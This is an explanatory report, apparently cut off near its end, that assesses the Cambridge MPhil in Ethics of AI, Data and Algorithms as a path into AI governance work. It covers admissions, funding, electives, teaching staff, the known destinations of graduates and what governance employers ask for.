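# The Cambridge MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms as a route into AI governance

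## What the degree is, who runs it and who is admitted

The MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms is a nine-month, full-time master's degree at the University of Cambridge. MPhil stands for Master of Philosophy, Cambridge's name for a one-year master's degree in any subject, including physics and engineering. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) runs the course. CFI is a Cambridge research centre where philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists study AI and its effects. The first students started in October 2023. Students attend seminars, write research essays under supervision and finish with a dissertation.

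### Ethics, safety and governance

AI ethics is the study of what is right, fair or harmful in how people build and use AI. A typical question is whether a bank may use a lending model that turns down one ethnic group more often than another. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially highly capable ones. People who work on it test, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a weapon. AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that steer how people develop and use AI, and the work of designing them.

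AI ethics and AI governance overlap. Someone who measures bias in a lending model is working on ethics, and would use the same skill in governance if a financial regulator hired them to decide what banks must report.

"AI governance" covers a wide range of jobs. Civil servants draft AI law, and regulators apply it. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test advanced models. Others work for international organisations, on technical standards committees, or in the policy and compliance teams of AI companies. The field also includes auditors, consultants, and researchers at universities and think tanks who advise any of these groups. The work that needs technical knowledge, such as testing models or setting limits on computing power, is called technical governance. Much of the rest depends on law, economics, or skill in analysis and writing.

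The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) now presents the degree as training for all three fields. Its programme site, *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*, lists topics including fairness, moral responsibility, catastrophic risk and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The site is aimed at people going on to a PhD, a role in policy or government, or a job in industry.

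This is a wider pitch than the original one, and the idea of the degree as a way into governance work came after the degree began. CFI's older *About the MPhil* described a degree for students who wanted to specialise "within AI ethics". Its *Frequently Asked Questions* said the course was aimed more at people planning a PhD or a career in researching or teaching AI ethics, and pointed working professionals to CFI's part-time master's instead.

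### How the degree came about

CFI began with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. The University announced the new centre in December 2015 and it opened in 2016. According to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), CFI's partners were the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Its stated goal was practical as well as academic, and its founders wanted strong links to technologists and the policy world from the start.

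The full-time master's came several years later. On 2 December 2022 Maya Ganesh, a senior research fellow at CFI, told a mailing list of internet researchers that colleagues were launching the degree. The funding deadline was 5 January, about five weeks later (Ganesh, 2022). The first students arrived in October 2023.

The degree formally belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy at first, although CFI ran it. The University of Cambridge still listed it under that faculty for 2025 entry, but by 2026 its directory had the degree under the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which was founded in 2023 and includes CFI. A search found no announcement of the move, so the exact date is unclear. The move probably made little difference to students, since CFI's staff do most of the teaching either way.

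By mid-2026, CFI also had a new executive director, Rachel Adams, while Stephen Cave remained academic director and was co-director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). Adams founded and heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, which ITH describes as a hub for research and action on inclusive and equitable approaches to governing AI. Her appointment is consistent with the degree's broader pitch, but no public evidence connects the two.

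### What applicants send

Applications go through the University's online portal. Besides a transcript, a CV and, where needed, proof of English, the University of Cambridge requires the following from applicants for 2027 entry:

- Two separate pieces of written work, each between 2,500 and 5,000 words. One long piece will not do. Footnotes and in-text references count towards the limit, while abstracts and bibliographies do not. Ideally both are academic writing on the ethics of AI, but CFI accepts samples on any subject. They need not come from a university course, provided the style is academic and the references are in order.
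- A statement of purpose of around 600 words, on why the applicant wants to study the field and how well prepared they are for research. It can draw on professional or personal experience as well as on reading.
- A research proposal of up to 500 words, with a title, setting out a problem for one of the essays or the dissertation and a way of tackling it. Nobody is held to it afterwards. Its purpose is to show that the applicant can pick a question small enough for a nine-month degree.
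- Two references. The University strongly recommends two academic referees for recent graduates, though it will accept one academic and one professional. People who left higher education more than six years ago may use two professional referees.

Applicants also fill in a questionnaire about their previous education, which gives the selectors context for their grades. They do not have to find a supervisor in advance. CFI gives admitted students a list of possible supervisors and helps match them with one during the course.

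Applicants are unlikely to be interviewed. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said in its guidance for 2024 entry that it did not typically hold interviews, and the University's current instructions do not mention them, so the written work carries a great deal of weight. Applicants coming from a job, or from a science degree with few essays, will probably find the two samples the slowest part of the application to prepare.

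### The academic standard

The published minimum for 2025 entry was a "high" 2:1, meaning a result towards the top of the upper second class of British undergraduate degrees. A 2:1 usually means an average of 60% to 69%. A First, the highest class, usually means 70% or more.

On the application form, however, applicants must confirm that they hold or expect a First, or the equivalent from another country, or else explain why CFI should consider them anyway. An applicant with a high 2:1 is therefore eligible but has to argue for an exception. In the 2024-entry round, CFI gave applicants 100 words for this explanation and told them that it was open to people whose path had not been straightforward. How often such arguments succeed is unknown.

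The rules on subject are much more relaxed, and the University welcomes applicants from any discipline. CFI's staff do not assume technical knowledge at the start, and describe it as one useful kind of preparation, alongside philosophy or sociology. The application form has a place to describe any earlier study of AI ethics, so some familiarity presumably helps.

The English requirement is fairly demanding. For 2025 entry it was 7.5 overall on the IELTS test, with at least 7.0 in each part, or 110 on the TOEFL.

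### Cost, funding and the December deadline

Course-listing websites disagree about the tuition fee, and a search of official pages found no current figure for home or overseas students. Applicants should use the fee on the finance tab of the University of Cambridge course page rather than the figures on listing websites.

For 2026/27, the Thomas and Ulla Kolbeck Foundation offered to support one student on this degree, covering both fees and living costs. The University of Cambridge values the award at £35,000 to £60,000 a year, which gives an official indication of the total cost. The range is presumably this wide because overseas students pay higher fees than home students. If so, a UK student needs roughly £35,000 for the year and an overseas student roughly £60,000.

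The University of Cambridge estimates that a single student in 2027/28 will need £1,725 a month for living costs, including £925 for accommodation and £305 for food, or £15,525 over nine months. The estimate excludes travel to Cambridge, visa fees and the health care surcharge that overseas students pay. Bringing a partner adds about 50% to the estimate, and each child adds about 30%. To be admitted, offer-holders must confirm that they can pay both the fee and their living costs.

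Most of the funding for 2027 entry requires an application by 8 December 2026. CFI offers up to two partial studentships a year. According to *CFI Funding*, CFI considers only people who apply by that deadline and indicate in the portal that they want funding. It weighs academic merit, financial need and the diversity of the cohort.

The University of Cambridge's Spärck AI scholarship covers all costs, and applicants who meet the deadline are considered automatically. In 2026/27, there were only about eight of these awards across this MPhil and five other Cambridge master's degrees, most of them technical, including machine learning and advanced computer science. The Kolbeck award has the same deadline and requires a connection to Germany. The published details covered 2026/27, and it was not clear from them whether either award will run again for 2027/28.

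Applicants in the United States who want a Gates Cambridge Scholarship have an earlier deadline, 14 October 2026 in this round, and CFI nominates only one of them. The UK government also offers loans towards master's degrees and updates the terms each year in *Support with living and other costs*.

These awards can reach at most a handful of students a year. Colleges and outside bodies fund some others, but many students probably pay for much of the degree themselves. Jai Patel, a member of the first cohort, wrote in a May 2024 testimonial for the University of Cambridge of being "lucky to be able to fund" the course. Without the course, Patel expected to have settled for a more traditional career for financial security.

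Applicants who miss the 8 December funding deadline may still get a place, but they can no longer get most of the funding. Those who meet the deadline can normally expect a decision in February. In the 2024-entry round, people who applied in the last window waited until about the beginning of June.

It is less certain whether applications will stay open after December this year. In October 2026 the University's application page gave 8 December as the final deadline for everyone, and CFI's programme site also puts the final deadline in December. In November the University's course overview and its page on teaching and assessment gave 28 February 2027 instead. The February date is probably right, because it is on the more recent versions of the pages and fits earlier years, when applications closed on 26 March 2024, 28 February 2025 and 26 February 2026. But a search found no notice of a change,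 and the University warns that some courses close early. It is safest to apply by 8 December, which anyone who needs funding has to do anyway. Anyone who misses that date should check with CFI's education office before relying on February.

### Who takes it

The best public evidence on the students is the 27 short profiles that the first cohort wrote about themselves for the *Current Students* page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The group photograph above the profiles is labelled "2024", but these students began in October 2023. CFI's programme site lists two of them under 2023–24.

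Fewer than half of the 27 wrote anything about their background. Those who did include people with backgrounds in philosophy and law, and two students who had studied computer science, each with a humanities subject. Three had earlier careers, in political campaigning, journalism and a government education ministry. These backgrounds are varied but lean towards the humanities and social sciences, and nobody describes working as an engineer or a machine learning researcher.

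Some students are counted more than once here because their interests overlap. Seven say they want to study AI governance, and six more mention law, regulation or policy but not governance. About ten write about justice in terms of bias, discrimination, inequality or oppression, and the count is fourteen with gender, feminist theory and the fair sharing of AI's benefits included. Five mention machine consciousness or sentience, and a sixth is concerned about AI systems that might suffer.

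Three of the 27 students name an interest in safety in the narrower sense, meaning alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) or extreme risks from AI. Two of those three are also among the seven who name governance, so eight students arrived with an interest in governance, alignment or extreme risk.

A student who came mainly for governance would therefore have found some classmates with the same interest in that first year, though more students cared about justice. These numbers are only a rough guide, because some of the profiles are a single line long and people's interests shift over a year of study. The students also applied when CFI still described the course as one in AI ethics, and its current, broader description may well attract a different mix.

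Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done so. A search found no figures for the size of later cohorts or the numbers of applications and offers. The First-class benchmark suggests that the degree may be very hard to get into, but there is no public admission rate to confirm this.

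## What students study and how they are examined

Students choose most of what they study. Each takes one core module, attends at least four electives, and writes two research essays and a dissertation on their own topics. This allowed members of the first cohort to take the same degree despite their very different interests. It also means that an employer can't tell from the degree's name what a graduate has studied.

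### The three terms

Cambridge teaches in three terms of about eight weeks each: Michaelmas, which starts in October, Lent in January and Easter in April.

In Michaelmas term, students take the core module, "Introduction to the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Course Content* lists eight sessions over four weeks for the first cohort. The early sessions covered what ethics is, the history of AI and whether any technology can be free of values. Later sessions covered current disputes, such as how bias gets into an AI system and whether people should defer to AI on moral questions, and the module ended with the problems of using AI across different cultures and on a large scale. The details may have changed since then, but the Centre still describes the core as an introduction to AI ethics and society.

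Students also start their electives in Michaelmas and write a 4,000-word research essay. CFI recommends, but does not require, a further module on how AI systems work.

In Lent term, students take more electives and write a second research essay, of 8,000 words. They then start presenting their dissertation research in work-in-progress seminars, which met twice a week from late Lent for the first cohort. Easter term is mainly for the dissertation, which can be up to 12,000 words.

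The dissertation counts for 50% of the final mark, according to the University of Cambridge. The two essays and an assessed presentation presumably make up most or all of the rest, but the University does not publish their weights. It can also use other formats, including written examinations, posters and projects. Students get a mark and an examiners' report on each piece of assessed writing and on the presentation. The examiners can ask for a viva, an oral examination on the dissertation, but normally don't.

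Nobody marks the electives. Students go to them for ideas and background, and can write all three pieces on subjects that no module covered.

### Contact time

The core module is 12 hours and each elective is 6, so a student who takes the minimum of four electives has 36 hours of taught classes in the year. Work-in-progress seminars add about 24 hours and one-to-one supervision adds 10, for a total of about 70 hours, or about three hours a week in term. Students lead the work-in-progress seminars, so staff teach or supervise for 46 of the 70 hours.

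These are minimum figures. A student who managed to attend all eight electives would have another 24 hours. The recommended technical module would presumably add more, but CFI doesn't publish its length.

Students spend most of their time on research, although the University classes the course as an equal mix of teaching and research. In 2023–24 half the electives ran in the last four weeks of Michaelmas and the other half in the first four weeks of Lent, so taught classes ended by about mid-February. After that, students attended seminars and supervisions and did a lot of writing.

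Supervision takes only ten hours, but it is important because it is the only teaching that deals directly with the work the examiners mark. The first cohort had one meeting for a short opening essay, two for the first research essay, three for the second and four for the dissertation. CFI has since dropped the opening essay, and the current split of meetings is not public.

Students who wrote testimonials for the course liked this arrangement. Mathilda Mulert, who took the degree in 2024–25, praised the freedom to research any topic and decided during the year to aim for a PhD. Joseph Fennell, from the first cohort, found it less pressured than taking notes for exams and liked exploring widely before the heavily weighted work began. CFI and the University use these testimonials to recruit students, so the testimonials are unlikely to include anyone who wanted more teaching.

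The freedom also means two students can leave with very different training. In the profiles on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms (ADA)* page, Sumaya Adan planned to study how to design global institutions for governing AI, while Ben Hawken's interests included whether machines can be truly creative and what value their art would have. Their studies could have had almost nothing in common beyond the 12 hours of core teaching and the shared seminars.

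CFI now encourages students to describe their combination of electives and essays on their CVs as a "stream", such as "AI Safety & Governance", "Ethics, Justice & Society" or "Policy & Regulation". A stream has no required modules, so an employer would learn more from the title of the student's dissertation.

### The electives in 2023–24 and the topics advertised now

A search found only one full list of electives, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published for the first year.

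| Elective | Convenors | Term | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Sentience and the Robot Rights Debate | Henry Shevlin | Michaelmas | When, if ever, a machine would matter morally |
| Gender and AI | Eleanor Drage, Apolline Taillandier | Michaelmas | Feminist and queer thought as a basis for AI ethics |
| Ethical Considerations in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence | Miri Zilka | Michaelmas | Auditing algorithms for bias; technical and legal definitions of fairness |
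| Race, Colonialism and AI | Stephen Cave, Kerry McInerney | Michaelmas | How racism and empire shaped the tech industry and still affect AI |
| Ethics of AI Prediction | Claire Benn | Lent | Moral risks in what AI allows people to know and classify |
| Evaluation of AI Systems | John Burden | Lent | Ways of testing AI, and why more capable systems are harder to test |
| AI Governance: Intelligence Rising | Haydn Belfield, Shahar Avin | Lent | International governance of future AI, through a role-playing game |
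| Theories of Socio-digital Design for Human-Centred AI | Alan Blackwell, Tomasz Hollanek | Lent | Social and political questions in the design of AI products |

*Intelligence Rising* was the most unusual of these. For three weeks students played a strategy game about a world in which AI was changing quickly, and in the fourth they discussed what such games can teach about international governance. Belfield and Avin had already used the game with decision makers in industry and policy. CFI would run an elective only if at least three people enrolled, and the list does not show whether all eight went ahead.

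CFI's 2026 description gives much more space to governance. It lists the geopolitics and economics of AI, forecasting, international agreements, and policy for frontier (the most capable) models. It still includes race, gender and colonialism. "Digital minds" is a new label for a subject Shevlin was teaching in the first year. It covers whether AI systems could be conscious and what people would owe them if they were.

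CFI also describes more active teaching than before, with structured debates, group projects and simulations of governance negotiations or organisational crises. These should help students who will have to argue a position in meetings. It is unclear how many hours they take.

CFI says that its advertised topics run through modules, seminars and research opportunities, and that the emphasis changes every year. A given topic might get a full elective, one guest lecture, or only the option of an essay if a supervisor is willing. A search found no public module list for 2025–26 or 2026–27, so it is unclear which of the newer topics CFI has taught as electives.

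There is better evidence for one of the original eight modules, *Theories of Socio-digital Design for Human-Centred AI*. The Cambridge Department of Computer Science and Technology's 2024–25 page for the module shows that students from this MPhil attend it. In 2025 the department also included the module in its draft pages for 2025–26, but with no content, which is weak evidence that it ran again.

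The written work has changed less. The first cohort wrote a critical analysis essay of up to 3,000 words, research essays of up to 5,000 and 7,000 words, and the dissertation, for a total of at most 27,000 words. The total is now about 24,000, and students write fewer but longer pieces before the dissertation. They lose an early, low-stakes essay, which was probably most useful to people arriving from science degrees or from work.

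### Does the course teach law and regulation?

Fennell's testimonial, which the University of Cambridge dates to 29 April 2024, contains the most useful public criticism of the course. Fennell warned applicants not to expect comprehensive coverage and wrote that there was "not much taught content on legal or regulatory frameworks". Fennell attributed this to governments still working those frameworks out. The UK had announced its AI Safety Institute only a month after the cohort arrived.

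This was one student's view of one year, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Fennell had listed AI governance as an interest on arrival and was otherwise very enthusiastic about the course, praising the core lectures, Burden's evaluation elective and the design elective as a strong foundation for work in governance, policy or auditing. The 2023–24 list also supports the criticism, since none of the eight electives was mainly about law. The closest were Zilka's, which compared legal and technical definitions of fairness, and *Intelligence Rising*, which dealt with international strategy.

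CFI now advertises teaching on the EU AI Act, regulation of particular sectors, the politics of setting standards and the design of regulatory institutions, which on paper answers much of the criticism. There is much less evidence that it teaches these topics. The clearest comes from the design elective, which listed "the EU AI Act in design practice" as one of eight likely topics for 2024–25, though that might have meant a single seminar.

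Everyone on CFI's part-time master's, the MSt in AI Ethics and Society, takes a module called "Governing AI", according to the University of Cambridge's *Residentials in Cambridge* page. They compare AI policies from around the world, study codes of practice and methods of impact assessment, and write a 4,500-word essay worth 14% of the final grade. The MPhil has no compulsory equivalent, so an MPhil student can graduate without attending a class or writing an essay on regulation.

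So the criticism probably applies less now than it did in 2024, but nobody outside the course can confirm that. An applicant who cares about law can ask CFI for the current module list to see whether any elective is mainly about regulation.

### Technical skill

The course teaches students about AI systems more than how to build or test them. CFI says the recommended technical module builds "intuition" for how the systems work. Its wider list of topics ranges from regression, a basic statistical method, to reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) and large language models. These topics could fill a degree, so a short module can presumably only outline them.

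Two of the first-year electives were more technical. Zilka's was a core module for Cambridge's engineering master's in machine learning. The MPhil students joined its four one-hour seminars, then had a two-hour workshop of their own. It covered faults in data that lead to biased results, with examples from criminal justice, healthcare and finance. Burden's elective covered what AI tests can and cannot establish. The design elective is based in the computer science department, but it has no practical work and requires no programming ability.

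The University of Cambridge says graduates should be able to analyse research across disciplines, put theory into practice, produce original research and present their ideas. It does not include programming or statistics among these skills, and no public description of the assessment lists either as a requirement.

CFI accepts empirical work in the essays, and a student who can already code could run an experiment on language models for the dissertation, given a suitable supervisor. Students without technical skills probably won't gain them unless they learn them in their own time. Technical governance roles require far more of these skills than most policy work does.

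### Who runs and teaches it

In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed Claire Benn, an associate professor, as director of the MPhil and Lucius Caviola, an assistant professor, as director of admissions at CFI. Caviola now uses the title "course director" on a personal website. The website appears to be more recent than the *People* page, so Caviola has probably replaced Benn, but a search found no announcement and did not establish Benn's current role.

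The director can make a difference on a course this small. Fennell credited Benn with good lectures, careers advice, quick responses to student feedback and regular emails about PhD openings. Caviola is an experimental psychologist who studies how people will respond to advanced AI, and leads Cambridge Digital Minds, an initiative the Institute for Technology and Humanity launched at CFI.

Several other people at CFI work on subjects close to governance. William Chan, a teaching fellow and data ethics consultant, contributes to the MPhil. Achim Rosemann, who leads a project on civil society's role in the global governance of AI, also contributes. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Inga Ulnicane* page, Inga Ulnicane specialises in the politics and policy of AI and has written commissioned reports for the European Parliament and the European Commission. Ulnicane would be an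 obvious supervisor for a dissertation on regulation, though no public page confirms a role on this degree.

Staff changes affect this course more than they would a degree with a fixed syllabus. CFI chooses electives to match its staff's research and finds dissertation supervisors among its own researchers. When a researcher leaves or cuts their hours, students may lose both an elective and the person best placed to supervise dissertations on that subject.

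The clearest recent case is Henry Shevlin. *Henry Shevlin CV* (Shevlin, 2026) lists a job as a philosopher at Google DeepMind from May 2026 and a continuing post as CFI's associate director for education. The student newspaper Varsity, in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, reported that Shevlin would keep teaching and researching at CFI part-time. The CV also lists eleven postgraduate modules that Shevlin has designed and taught, including one on AI safety and existential risk, and more than 30 master's dissertations supervised since 2023 across three Cambridge degrees, or roughly ten a year. If Shevlin now does less of this work, other staff will have to take on some of it, and not all of them will know the same subjects.

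Machine minds should remain a topic, because Caviola works on them too. The future of *Intelligence Rising* is less clear. CFI still advertises simulations of governance negotiations, and Avin was still at the Institute for Technology and Humanity in May 2026, but no public page shows whether the original elective continues.

### A year aimed at governance

Suppose a student wants to work for a regulator on rules for the most capable AI models. The current electives are not public, so this example uses the 2023–24 list.

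In Michaelmas the student takes the core module, the recommended technical module and Zilka's elective on auditing. The first essay is on whether developers should have to publish the results of safety tests before they release a model. In Lent the student takes evaluation, *Intelligence Rising* and the design elective. All three ran in the same four weeks, so this is the busiest part of the year, with about four and a half hours of electives a week. The second essay compares how the EU and the UK treat the companies that develop the most capable models. The dissertation is on one problem from that comparison, such as how a regulator that can't run a company's tests itself could check them.

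This would be good preparation in some respects. Over the year, the student would have written up to 24,000 words on closely related questions, with a supervisor's comments on each piece, and would have a dissertation to show employers.

There would still be large gaps. The student would have read the EU AI Act for an essay, but might never have had a class on how lawyers interpret legislation or how regulators enforce it. Six hours on evaluation should help the student ask good questions about a test report, but would not prepare them to run the test. They might have studied no economics. Because the assessed writing consists of long academic essays, they would get little practice at writing the short briefings that officials and ministers read.

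Students can fill some of these gaps by going to lectures in other departments. The University encourages this, and MPhil students have so few timetabled classes that they have time for it. They would have to find the lectures themselves and fit them around their essays.

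## Where graduates have gone and what that shows

Jai Patel got a full-time job at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, before finishing the course. In a testimonial for the University of Cambridge dated 10 May 2024, Patel credited "the network I got exposed to" and "the signal of the masters programme". Patel had expected to wait many years for a career in AI because openings were scarce and competition was fierce. Patel also received offers of research fellowships.

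This is the clearest public claim that the degree led to a governance job. Patel wrote it while a student, and a search found no later page about Patel's career, so it is unclear what the job involved or how long it lasted.

Elizabeth Dearden-Williams also works at AISI, as an AI risk adviser, according to the Algorithmic Majorities Project's *Meet Our Team*. All six members of that project took the MPhil. Dearden-Williams had a Cambridge BA in politics and international relations before starting the course, and mentions no earlier career.

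Sumaya Adan, from the first cohort, has also worked in government. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan*, Adan was an AI risk adviser in the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the UK's science and technology department. The work covered international organisations and the design of institutions, close to what Adan had planned to study on the MPhil. Adan is now a research affiliate at the Oxford initiative.

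AISI is part of the same department, so all three of these government jobs were in one department. The search found nobody at a regulator, in another country's government or on the staff of an international organisation.

### The thirteen graduates

A search of staff pages, biographies and testimonials found what 13 graduates did after the course. Six were in the first cohort. Another six are the members of the Algorithmic Majorities Project. They probably all took the degree in 2024–25, because one of them, Mathilda Mulert, did and writes of meeting the rest of the team on the course. The thirteenth is Jake Charnock, whose year is not public.

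| Most recent main activity found | Graduates | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral study | 5 | Two at Cambridge, two at Oxford, one at the Australian National University |
| Research organisations and non-profits | 3 | Two of them work on AI governance |
| UK government | 2 | Both at AISI |
| Consultancy and independent research | 2 | Both had similar careers before the degree |
| School teaching | 1 | Also writes and does research |

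Each person appears once in the table, so Adan is under research organisations rather than government. Charnock is in the same row. ERA, which runs a research fellowship, lists Charnock under AI governance and describes work on risk management and the policies of the leading AI companies.

The largest group went on to doctoral study, which fits CFI's original description of the degree as preparation for a PhD. Cambridge MPhil students have no automatic right to continue and have to apply, either to CFI's own PhD in AI and Society or to another department. None of these five appears to have chosen CFI's PhD.

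Some of the doctoral projects are much closer to governance than others. Zoya Yasmine is writing a law thesis on trade secrets in medical technology and how they interact with patents, data protection and whistleblower protections, according to the University of Oxford's *Zoya Yasmine*. Suvradip Maitra studies the politics of digital identity schemes and national AI projects, with a focus on India. Mulert studies the ethics of simulated gendered violence, for example in video games and chatbot role-play. Nobody will know for some years how many of the five end up in governance.

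Several of the doctoral students have also worked outside universities. Raphael Hernandes has been a data journalist at the Guardian. Abdullah Hasan Safir has been a research scientist intern at Microsoft, according to Capturing Cambridge's *Abdullah Safir*. Yasmine has worked at several healthcare and AI organisations, including BenevolentAI, which uses AI to develop drugs. The University of Oxford profile gives no dates for these jobs, so some may have come before the MPhil. The search found nobody whose main job is now at a technology company, although the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* lists jobs at AI companies among the careers the degree can lead to. The search may well have missed some people, since company staff are less likely than academics to have a public biography that lists their degrees.

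The six members of the Algorithmic Majorities Project are a useful check on the official testimonials because neither CFI nor the University picked them. Besides Dearden-Williams, Maitra and Mulert, the team includes a high school maths teacher in Washington, DC, a researcher and consultant on technology and inequality, and a philosophy researcher affiliated with a non-profit. Only one of the six clearly works in AI governance. The team is also an unusual sample, because all six wanted to keep doing research together after the course and several work mainly on inequality. Governance jobs may therefore be less common among them than in their year as a whole.

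### What share of graduates work in governance?

Only the first cohort has a public list of members, on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence site, so even a rough calculation is possible only for that year. Searches for 12 of the 27 members found what six of them went on to do. Three (Patel, Adan and Daniel Stone) have worked in or near governance, and the other three are doctoral students. The later careers of the remaining 21 are unknown, because the searches found nothing for six and did not cover the other 15.

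The share of the cohort that went into governance is between 11% (3 of 27), if none of those 21 did, and 89% (24 of 27), if all of them did. Stone works on how narratives about AI affect public attitudes and policy choices, according to Tech Policy Press' *Daniel Stone*, which makes Stone a borderline case. If Stone isn't counted as working in governance, the range is 7% to 85%.

The true figure is probably not near either end of the range, but this evidence isn't enough to narrow it much further. The other 21 may not resemble the six, because researchers and journalists tend to have public profiles, while graduates in ordinary office jobs may never mention the degree online. The search could also have missed some governance staff, since many civil servants have no public biography.

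A more thorough search would help, though perhaps not enough. As an invented example, suppose it found 5 of the 27 graduates in governance and 10 doing something else, with 12 still untraced. The true share in governance could then be anywhere from 19% to 63%, so an applicant still wouldn't know whether most graduates went into governance or only a small minority.

### How the degree might help

A student could gain useful knowledge and written work from the degree, meet people who later help with a job, or benefit from having Cambridge on a CV. Some evidence supports each of these, mostly from one or two people.

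The best evidence that graduates use knowledge from the MPhil in their later work comes from Hernandes, in the University of Cambridge's *The researcher analysing far-right rhetoric on Facebook*. Hernandes's first research project on the course tested whether large language models can reliably sort data into categories. Hernandes later used this training to design the tests for a Guardian investigation, which had to classify thousands of posts from UK Facebook groups that spread far-right ideas. The investigation was shortlisted for the 2026 European Press Prize.

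The investigation was journalism, but auditing an AI system for a regulator would take a similar skill. But Hernandes was an unusual student, who arrived with ten years in journalism and could already code. According to the European Press Prize's *Raphael Hernandes*, Hernandes also won the prize for the best overall performance on the MPhil. Some of the methods came from outside the degree. The University's research methods programme taught Hernandes to map the links between the Facebook groups.

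Students have made other contacts through the course. Hernandes worked part-time as a research assistant at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) while studying. Yasmine wrote a 2026 conference paper on human oversight of AI with John Burden and four others. Burden taught the first cohort's elective on evaluation, but it is not clear whether he and Yasmine began working together during the MPhil. The members of the Algorithmic Majorities Project met as classmates. CFI also brings in guest speakers from AI companies and policy organisations.

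None of these graduates publicly names a contact who led to a particular job. Patel comes closest by crediting the "network", but in the same testimonial praises the student AI community and the city's technical community as well as the academics and classmates. Students on other Cambridge courses can meet many of the same people.

The evidence on the Cambridge name is weaker still, consisting mainly of Patel's remark about the degree's "signal", meaning what it suggests about an applicant's ability. A recruiter can infer that someone with a Cambridge MPhil probably had very good grades and got through selective admissions, which would be useful to know even if the course had taught them nothing. Patel could only see this from the applicant's side, and AISI's recruiters may have cared more about something else. The name presumably added less for Dearden-Williams, who already had a Cambridge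 degree.

### Would they have got these jobs anyway?

Many of the 13 graduates might have succeeded without the course, and crediting it with their success would then be a selection effect. This is a serious problem here because at least six of them had relevant work experience before they started.

Among the graduates who work in governance, Adan is the clearest example of someone who was in the field before the MPhil. The University of Cambridge's *Sumaya Adan*, a profile from before the course, describes Adan as an AI governance researcher. By then Adan had worked with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, another Cambridge research centre, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks regulation of autonomous weapons. The MPhil may have helped with Adan's later government job.

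Stone's current post is even weaker evidence of the degree's effect on careers. Stone is executive director of Diffusion.Au and already held that title in April 2018, according to the Chifley Research Centre's *Daniel Stone* (2018). The MPhil began more than five years later, so it can't have led to the post, though it may have changed the work Stone does there.

Graduates outside governance also had research or professional experience before the degree. Safir had been a research assistant at CFI and helped to organise a conference there, according to Gates Cambridge's *Abdullah Hasan Safir*. Maitra had practised as a privacy and technology lawyer in Australia. The consultant on the Algorithmic Majorities team had spent seven years in research and consultancy on gender equality and diversity in Latin America.

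Fellowships make the degree's effect even harder to isolate. Adan held a 2024 fellowship at IAPS, according to IAPS's *Sumaya Nur Adan*, and a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Charnock has been a fellow at ERA and at MATS, a research training programme. The MPhil may have helped them win these fellowships, or the fellowships may have done more for their careers than the MPhil.

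Patel and Dearden-Williams are better evidence that the degree makes a difference, because neither describes an earlier job in AI. Patel also gives a specific account of what would probably have happened without the degree, though this is a guess. Patel was also lucky to be looking for work when AISI was only about six months old and building up its staff. Dearden-Williams probably finished a year later, which suggests that the route was still open after the first year. Still, these are only two people, and both might have impressed AISI without a master's.

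The official testimonials add little evidence about where graduates go. The University published its testimonials in April and May 2024, before the writers had finished the degree. CFI's programme site now carries three, from Patel, Mulert and Yasmine, and only Patel's mentions getting a job. The testimonials are recruitment material, so they are unlikely to include anyone who spent a year looking for work.

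### What data would help

The UK's Graduate Outcomes survey contacts graduates about 15 months after they finish. The first cohort should have received it in late 2025, and the second in autumn 2026. Published results usually cover a whole subject or university, so a course this small may not appear separately. But universities receive their own graduates' answers, and applicants can ask CFI whether it has totals for the MPhil. They can also ask how CFI defines governance work, because the survey's standard job categories would probably group an AISI adviser with many other kinds of civil servant.

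CFI could copy the simple format of the University of Oxford's *BPhil Alumni Information*. For each year, it gives the number of graduates from the BPhil, Oxford's master's-level degree in philosophy, and lists what some of them went on to do. It gives destinations for seven of the 19 graduates in 2023. Six went on to doctorates and one became a Reuters correspondent in Beijing. Because the total is given, readers can see that 12 graduates' destinations are missing.

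The most useful figures for the MPhil would be the number of graduates in each kind of work after one year and after three, along with the number who did not reply. CFI would also need to report how many had worked on AI before starting the course.

Finding out whether the degree affected graduates' careers would require comparing them with similar people who did not take it. One possible comparison group is applicants who got an offer but could not afford to attend. They would have met the same academic standard, but they would probably be less wealthy than the students who attended, which could also affect their careers.

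Even then, one year of data would not be enough. Suppose 14 of 27 graduates were working in governance, against 8 of 27 people in the comparison group. The gap would be 22 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval (a standard measure of uncertainty due to chance) would run from about −3 to +48 points, so the degree might have had no effect. With the same proportions over four cohorts, the interval would narrow to roughly 9 to 35 points. The fourth cohort finishes in the summer of 2027.

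## How it compares with technical degrees, policy degrees and fellowships

### What employers ask for

None of ten recent adverts for governance jobs requires a master's degree. The sample is small and mostly from London, and some employers may still prefer applicants with one. But the adverts give a reasonable idea of what a graduate would need to offer.

Two of the ten jobs are at the AI Security Institute (AISI), and neither advert has a date. AISI writes in its *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert that it is "not looking for a particular CV". The adviser manages research projects on how AI affects what people believe and do, so applicants must be able to follow academic research but won't carry it out. The salary is £44,620 to £52,090. An MPhil graduate who has also organised something practical would be a good candidate.

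The AI Security Institute's Strategy Associate job pays about the same, but applicants must have worked in strategy consultancy or in an organisation's central strategy team. Someone who went straight from a first degree to the MPhil would therefore not meet the essential criteria. Knowledge of AI governance is desirable but not essential.

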